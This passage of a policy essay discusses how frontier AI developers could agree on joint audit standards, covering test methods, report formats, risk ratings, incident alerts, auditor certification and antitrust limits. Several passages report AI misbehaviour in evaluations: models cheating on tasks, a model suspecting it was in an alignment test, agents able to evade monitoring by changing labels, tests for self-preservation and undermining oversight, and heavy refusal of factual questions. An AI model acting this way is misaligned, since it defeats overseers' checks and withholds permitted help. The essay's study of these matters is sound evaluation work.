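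The Forum suggests focusing confirmation on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. Reruns can reveal programming errors, or show that a small change in wording greatly changes the score. An expert still has to review the test's design, because reruns can't show whether it measures the right thing. A biology quiz, for instance, might measure general knowledge of microbes rather than the ability to make a weapon.

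Comparing two developers' models also requires a common method, but a common method can make a model look weaker than it is. The result depends partly on the "harness", the software that gives the model its tools, memory and chances to retry. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better in long hacking tests when the harness condenses earlier work so the model can keep track of it. A standard harness without this feature would have been fair to every model but would have underestimated what an attacker could do with GPT-5.5. OpenAI therefore recommends a fixed set-up for comparisons and the strongest credible set-up for measuring a dangerous ability. It also asks evaluators to test its models at least once through Codex, which is sensible but makes an OpenAI product part of the method.

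Scoring rules matter just as much. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes that involved cheating. If one auditor counts such successes and another doesn't, their results can't be meaningfully compared. A joint standard could require auditors to report both figures.

### The danger of fixing methods too early

Governments have cautiously started to write guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is for third-party evaluators and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document covers automated tests, in which software scores each answer without direct human judgement. Another language model often does the scoring, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation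 of large language models* (2026) from Australia's Department of Industry. Interviews, reviews of safety decisions and searches through logs need different guidance.

NIST, the American standards agency, is going in another direction. Its August 2026 draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of one test for everybody. The developers' association had earlier asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models, in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

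Firms have good reason to be cautious about standardising test methods. A developer that knows the standard test can train its models to pass it, and an auditor that has passed every model with the same method for two years has little reason to try another. The method can also stop working, for example once models learn to recognise it.

But delay has a drawback too, because developers will keep using whatever methods suit them. Tlaie and Farrell contrast AI with nuclear energy, where recognised international guidelines and national regulators coordinate safety. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, complained that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of tests of general-purpose models, even as European law began to require such tests.

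Developers and auditors could agree on common methods that expire after a set period, perhaps six months. When METR changed its tasks and software for measuring time horizons, it announced the change and retested models with the new set-up. A joint standard could require the same, so that readers can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a new test. It could also reserve part of each audit for the auditor's own methods and require the auditor to report those results separately from the common tests. In a 20-day audit, for example, eight days of common tests would leave 12 for exploring.

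### Report format

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way to report the context of an evaluation. The information could go on a separate card or into an existing system card. Evaluators would justify their choices, state their assumptions and describe the limitations. They would also answer six groups of questions:

- Who are the auditors, and what relevant experience do they have?
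- What did they examine, and when will the result become out of date?
- How did they test it, and how should readers interpret the scores?
- What access, time, money and computing power did they have?
- Who chose and paid them?
- Who reviewed the work, and how can people request corrections?

To find out how much of this evaluators already report, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models published between 2023 and early 2025. Each report got two points per item for full information, one for minimal information and zero for none.

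| Information | Average score out of 2 |
| --- | --- |
| What the evaluators examined | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Review and corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment | 0.15 |

Only seven reports gave any information about access and resources, and only three about selection and payment. None got full marks for either item. Average scores across all the items ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 among Google DeepMind's four reports, so practice varied even within one company.

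The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were. An evaluator could get full marks for explaining why nobody had reviewed its work. The sample also mixes outside evaluations with developers' own reports, for which questions about who chose the auditor are less relevant. But readers of an outside audit most need to know about access and payment, and METR's and AISI's reports scored zero for payment too.

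In its 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI says reports should state the claim under test, the content of the tests, the exact system, the budget, how the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how they checked that the result was valid. Validity checks can show that a result is less reassuring than it looks. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples.

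OpenAI's list doesn't cover who chose and paid the evaluator, or who could edit the report. A joint format should therefore combine the playbook with audit cards. For METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the added lines would record that METR took no fee, had free access to the model and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

Governments haven't settled how strict a format should be. AISI reports that members of the international network saw the value of templates but, because evaluations differ so much, left open how flexible the templates should be. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain what they are testing for and which users the test represents, but would let them withhold dangerous details, such as biological datasets or working attacks. A fixed first page followed by a free-form report would probably suit most audits.

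A common format would also help companies that build on another organisation's model. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, these criteria should make evidence easier to reuse when different organisations develop the model, the infrastructure and the application.

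### Severity ratings and common risk thresholds

One developer might rate a finding like SecureBio's about GPT-6.2 Astra and DNA screening as minor because the filters protect customers, while another might rate it as serious because trusted users can have the filters turned off. A joint severity scale could require one rating with the safeguards working and one without them. It would also account for how many people could suffer, whether the harm is reversible, and how much skill and money an attacker would need.

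Security researchers already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. AI auditors have no equivalent, and each developer's safety framework uses its own categories. With a shared scale, a developer couldn't avoid a delay by calling a serious finding "moderate". The auditor should assign the rating, and the developer could publish its objections.

Common risk thresholds are much more controversial. A rating describes how bad a problem is, while a threshold determines what the developer must then do, such as stop training or keep the model off the market. Supporters have a strong commercial argument. If one developer holds back a dangerous model and its competitor sells a similar one, the careful developer loses money and the public is hardly any safer.

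One objection is that many of the measurements are too imprecise for a shared threshold. By METR's main estimate, the speed-up at Anthropic could plausibly have been anything from 1.5 to 2.8 times. If all developers had agreed to stop at a speed-up of 2 times, nobody could have said with confidence whether Anthropic had to stop.

People also disagree about which harms should count. Kalkar and colleagues criticise a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. It wouldn't act on a hiring system that unfairly rejected 100,000 applicants. Kalkar and colleagues fear that developers' priorities will draw attention away from harms that are already common,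 and they would have lawmakers decide which systems need independent checks.

If developers set risk limits together, they could also place them just above what their current models can do. It would be better to start with a common scale and let each developer publish its own limits on it. Readers could then see which developer tolerates the most risk, and governments could use the published limits as a starting point if they later set a common one.

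### Incident alerts

Other developers may well have had a gap like the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. Auditors' contracts usually forbid them from warning other companies about such a problem. A joint standard could require the audited company to send the others a short warning once it has fixed the problem, or after a set number of days if it hasn't. The company might say only that monitoring can fail if it relies on labels that agents can change.

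Under existing rules, incident reports mostly go to governments. The Frontier Model Forum wants protocols for sharing findings that protect commercially sensitive information. Kalkar and colleagues propose passing anonymous summaries of recurring failures to standards bodies and policymakers. These summaries would help people write better standards, but a summary that appears months later won't help a developer whose agents can exploit the same gap today.

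Developers' lawyers are likely to object that a warning could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and security staff are likely to object that it could help attackers. A standard form with no customer data, model details or working instructions would reduce both risks. It should also leave out launch plans and prices, which competitors have no safety reason to share.

### Auditor qualifications

If all six developers accepted the same qualification, an auditor would have to prove its competence only once. Kalkar and colleagues suggest tests like those for forensic laboratories, in which candidates work on cases with known answers. For example, an applicant could receive transcripts from 20 agents and have to identify the three that had falsified records. A good test would also include cases where the evidence doesn't support any conclusion, to see whether the applicant says so.

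States have begun to write their own rules for auditors. California will let organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers, and its separate register of AI auditors takes effect by 2029. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved organisations. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of developers, and its annual audits begin in 2028. If states accept it, a joint standard could spare auditors from having to meet a different definition of competence in each state.

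The main objection is that a common qualification could produce auditors who all think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often share ideas about which risks matter. If these people write the qualifying exam, it may exclude anyone who worries about other risks. The exam should therefore test practical skills, not opinions about AI. Audit teams should also include people from other fields, such as doctors when the model gives medical advice.

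### What should stay separate

Auditors shouldn't share their private tests. Suppose eight auditors hold the same secret questions, and each has a 5% chance per year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%, and a single leak spoils the test for all eight. If each auditor has its own questions, a leak spoils only that auditor's test.

Separate tests make it harder to compare models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that developers give their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many companies' models and share the results but not the questions. In the short term, it recommends that developers agree on how to run public benchmarks. Both ideas would make results more comparable without giving every auditor the same secret questions.

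Auditors should also choose their own methods for the exploratory part of an audit, even where a common test exists. The Frontier Model Forum says that confidence grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. This only works if they reach those conclusions separately. If two auditors of the same model compare notes too early, the more senior one may persuade the other to drop a justified doubt. They should each reach their own conclusions before comparing notes and then publish any disagreement, because a reader can learn more from two conflicting reports than from a vague compromise.

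Developers should keep their release dates separate as well. A joint rule can bar developers from selling a model until they have answered the serious findings, but each developer should decide when to launch after that. If six developers agreed to release their models on the same day, the few qualified auditors would have to do most of their work in the same weeks, and a problem with one model could hold up the other five. Competitors who agreed on launch dates would also risk an antitrust case.

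## How firms could cooperate, and what limits them

Developers could agree on joint audit rules in their trade association, at the meetings promised in the White House accord, in formal standards committees, or through a self-regulator that three of them plan to set up. As of December 2026, none of these can force a developer to follow a rule.

### Where developers already meet

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund the Forum and agreed in 2025 to share information through it about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities. The Forum could probably draft a contract template or report format quickly, because the companies' specialists already work together there. But auditors, customers and governments aren't members, and a company that ignores the Forum's advice risks little more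 than embarrassment.

The six companies that signed the accord also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, Mascellino reports. They include Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX but not Microsoft or Amazon. The two-page accord appears to leave open how the companies would vote and whether auditors could attend. The meetings could still be useful this winter because all six must hire an auditor by the same date and will face many of the same practical questions.

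Formal standards bodies let more people take part. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, including China's, with one vote each. A company can influence the result only through its national body. A draft passes if two-thirds of the members working on it approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

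ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard. A developer that releases a model every two months would release 18 in that time. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, also find considerable ambiguity about what should be standardised for advanced AI, when, and by whom.

American standards bodies have started work on a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models, and ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites industry, government, academics and civil society to help write it. Auditors and critics can therefore join, but someone has to pay for their time, and large developers can more easily afford to send people to meetings for years.

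### A self-regulator for AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different kind of body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokers fund FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them. Nearly every American firm that sells securities to the public has to belong, and FINRA can fine or expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA.

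Under Hassabis's plan, developers would share new models with the body 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). The reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition for selling a model. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts this with two rivals' ideas. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block a release from the agency's first day. Sam Altman wanted an American-led international forum modelled on the nuclear watchdog, the IAEA.

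The government seemed interested in Hassabis's idea. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a Bloomberg report, published three days later, that the White House was reviewing a similar plan developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

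In September, CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

By the end of the month, the three companies had dropped the government's role from the plan. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies intended to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (a working title) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. No launch appears to have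 been announced by early December, so the accord's signatories will probably hire their auditors before anyone can certify them.

The change matters because FINRA's power comes from the law. A broker that FINRA expels can't do business with the public, but a developer that left the new authority could keep selling its models. The authority could refuse to give the developer a certificate, but that would harm the developer only if large customers or insurers asked for one. Stan notes that the companies hadn't set out any enforcement powers.

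| Arrangement | Who decides | Who is absent | What enforces the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Auditors, customers, governments, Chinese developers | Members' own promises |
| Meetings under the accord | The six signatories | Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese developers | Political pressure |
| ISO | National standards bodies | In practice, groups that can't afford to take part | Laws and contracts that require the standard |
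| Hassabis's July proposal | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Unclear | Nothing at first; later perhaps access to the market |
| Standards Authority, as planned in September | Apparently Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Government; Meta's chief opposed the idea | Not settled |

The new authority could usefully write contract templates and report formats. I would worry much more about letting it certify auditors, because the audited companies would then decide who is fit to audit them. It would help to give developers only a minority of its board seats and to let auditors appeal to someone outside the industry.

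### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Developers can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 and published their results that August. Each company ran some of its internal safety tests on the other's public models through an API. Both relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests.

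Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to undermine oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons.

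OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They did well at following higher-priority instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but were less good than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Which company's models ranked higher on this test would therefore depend on whether wrong answers or refusals were counted.

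The exercise gave each company a check by experts who had good tests and knew what to look for. But a rival isn't independent. It may want to make a competitor look bad, or it may go easy because its own models are next. It may also learn something that helps it build a better product. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service. Auditors should have access that a commercial dispute can't end.

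Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so the results came too late to change those releases. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis from March 2026 suggesting that fear of antitrust law may keep companies from testing each other's unreleased models. That may be part of the explanation, but a company also has a commercial reason not to show a competitor its next product.

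OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published a second round. In September 2026, Musk proposed a much bigger exercise in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would let rivals test their models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). If eight companies each tested the other seven companies' models, every round would need 56 tests, and each company would reveal its unreleased model to seven competitors. It would be simpler to have a neutral organisation run everyone's tests, as *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests.

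### What competition law allows

American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements among rivals, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", considering whether the agreement harms competition, whether it also benefits competition, and whether the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

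A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. If an illegal agreement made 10 million subscribers overpay by $2 a month for six months, they would lose $120 million, and the companies could owe them $360 million.

Safety isn't a general excuse for restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and an industry can't overrule that decision by agreement. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably prevents the authorities from weighing lost competition against safety benefits.

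These rules affect the possible parts of a joint audit standard very differently:

| Joint step | Example | Likely legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical standard | Every audit report lists the auditor's access, time and payment | Low |
| Auditor qualification | All six companies hire only certified auditors | Moderate; lower if any competent auditor can qualify |
| Condition for release | No launch until the developer has answered serious findings | Moderate; lower if each company then picks its own date |
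| Auditors' fees | All six agree to pay no more than $1 million per audit | High, because the buyers are fixing a price |
| Exchange of release plans | Companies tell each other their launch dates | High, because rivals could use the dates to avoid competing |
| Slowdown | All six delay their next models by six months | Very high, because customers get less |

A common report format may even increase competition, because customers can compare models more easily. A joint promise to hire only auditors who work under AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, carries more legal risk, because a court might see it as a boycott of other auditors. Companies would be safer making the promise separately.

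European competition law draws a similar line. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' work on a standard filler neck for the tank that holds the cleaning fluid. AI developers could likewise agree on a file format for test results, but they shouldn't agree not to exceed the minimum safeguards.

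A 2004 American law gives some antitrust protection to standards bodies that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. Courts must judge their standard-setting by the rule of reason, and a body that has notified the government pays only actual losses if it is found liable. An authority run by three developers would probably struggle to qualify. Even if it did, the law wouldn't protect the companies taking part.

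Companies can still sway an open standards process by packing a meeting with their supporters. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to attend a meeting of a fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of its widely used electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that antitrust law applied to this conduct. A body that sets AI audit standards could guard against such tactics by giving each organisation one vote and limiting developers' share of the votes.

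FINRA's government supervision also has a legal benefit. In 1975, the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law didn't apply to the commission rates that stock exchanges set, because Congress had assigned the SEC to supervise them. By leaving the government out, the three developers would give up their best chance of similar protection from antitrust law.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei urged AI companies to cooperate on slowing development and improving safety. He wrote that it would help for the government to mediate "or at least enable" talks between them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for these talks, which officials wouldn't have to attend. Altman replied that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. He is right about most technical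 standards, but a joint slowdown would be legally very risky without one.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that Altman, Musk and Hassabis joined an illegal agreement when they publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he made them, and that a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money.

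The plaintiffs also point to a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July. It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on governments to support a global effort. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

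To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the executives had agreed to do something, rather than merely supported the same idea in public, and that the agreement had harmed the plaintiffs. Harm could be difficult to show because Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, although Google might have released more without any agreement.

No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The reported claims concern the slowdown, not joint audit standards, but the companies' lawyers may now be wary of any meeting between competitors. The companies could reduce the antitrust risk by publishing an agenda, having an antitrust lawyer attend, and keeping launch dates, prices and product plans out of the discussion.

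### An exemption or clearer guidance

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities. One warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted government regulation instead. At least one thought any explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope.

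The experts were answering a question about slowdowns, the hardest case. One of them suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Several of the experts mentioned business review letters, in which the Department of Justice states whether it currently intends to challenge a company's proposed plan. The developers could submit a draft audit standard and get an answer before adopting it. But a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented a lawsuit like the subscribers'.

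The two American competition authorities are also rewriting their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In its comments on the new guidelines, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for "safe harbors" for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. These would describe conduct that the authorities promise not to challenge, which could include sharing short incident alerts with no customer or product information.

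Supporters of clearer antitrust rules argue that uncertainty does harm even if nobody gets sued. Lawfare points out that perceived risk can stop cautious companies from cooperating. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that companies may avoid joint tests and information sharing that would clearly benefit the public. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because nobody can easily count projects that never started. A company that doesn't want to share information can also use antitrust law as an excuse.

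Some senators want narrower changes to antitrust law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a July bill, ties an antitrust exemption to AI security threats, such as the theft of model weights or the use of mass queries to copy a model. This could make it easier for firms to warn competitors about a new attack, but it wouldn't cover a general slowdown. Senators also tried to attach an exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold's September report, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

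The Trump administration is suspicious of anything broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, a much bigger request than Amodei's waiver for talks. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the exemption request a ruse.

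I think the experts are mostly right. Guidance and a business review letter should be enough for report formats, contract terms and secure testing. If a slowdown becomes necessary, the government should order it. A legal order could cover companies that would never join a voluntary agreement, and it wouldn't leave competitors to decide how much to compete.

### Weak rules

Even a standard that is legal may be too weak to be useful. Suppose the six signatories of the accord are negotiating the minimum time for testing a model before release. The longest minimums they would accept are 30, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 5 business days. If all six have to agree, the minimum will be 5 days. If four votes are enough, it can be 15, but the two companies that lose the vote may leave the accord.

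Weak rules can also help companies justify doing less. A developer that used to allow 20 days of testing could cut that to five and truthfully say it meets the industry standard. The published standard should therefore show how each company voted and which companies do more than the minimum.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers have valuable expertise but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them", noting that developers have weakened earlier safety commitments. ARI's plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would have a regulator set the standards using evidence from industry, government and independent researchers. The standards could never fall below a level already set.

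This would stop companies from gradually weakening the rules, but the regulator should protect the level of safety while letting auditors replace outdated tests.

Someone also has to act when a company fails a safety check. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed safety checks, mandatory repairs and clear responsibilities. A joint body could provide the first two, but a voluntary one would struggle to make a powerful member repair anything. Congress or the states would have to make the standard binding to force repairs.

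### Costs for small developers

A $1 million audit would be a negligible expense for the largest developers, but it would cost a developer with $10 million in annual revenue 10% of that revenue. Large companies may sincerely want strict rules and still benefit when smaller competitors can't afford to follow them.

The simplest remedy is to exempt small companies. California exempts those with annual revenue of $500 million or less from most of its AI law, though a $1 million audit would be only 0.2% of revenue for a company at that limit. But a small company can build a dangerous model, especially by retraining one that somebody else has published. A better rule would depend on what the model can do. Every developer could run a cheap first set of tests, and only those whose models came close to a dangerous level of capability would need a full audit. The largest developers could pay into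 a fund that covers most of the cost for small ones.

Small developers also need a say in the standard. Otherwise the large companies could, for example, require a secure testing facility that they already own and that would cost a start-up millions of dollars. Before adopting a rule, the standards body could ask two or three small developers to try it and publish what it cost them.

### Developers outside the agreement

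No Chinese company signed the accord, and none belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or appears to have a role in the planned Standards Authority. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes Chinese developers as only months behind American ones. If American companies held back a dangerous model, a similar one might appear elsewhere before they had solved the problem. This weakens the case for a long voluntary slowdown more than the case for audits. If an audit finds a gap in Anthropic's monitoring, for example, Anthropic benefits from closing it regardless of what its Chinese competitors do.

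ISO gives China a vote but works slowly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that government testing institutes contribute to international standards and compares three groups that could do so: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI, those countries plus China, and a group open to the whole world. The countries could start with something that doesn't require sharing secrets, such as a common form for reporting incidents.

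A government could also require an audit before anyone sells a model in its market, wherever the developer is based. Hassabis's original proposal could have led to such a rule. The rule would work fairly well for models that customers use through the developer's website, but not for open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. The government could require large cloud companies to host only audited models, but someone with enough chips could still run an unaudited one.

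Once a model's weights are published, auditors can study its internals and retrain it to see how dangerous it could become, without needing the developer's permission. Large developers could pay an independent group to do this for every powerful open-weight model, Chinese or American, and publish the results. The group would still lack the training data and the developer's records, but businesses would at least know what they were installing, and other developers would have early warning of what attackers could do with the model.
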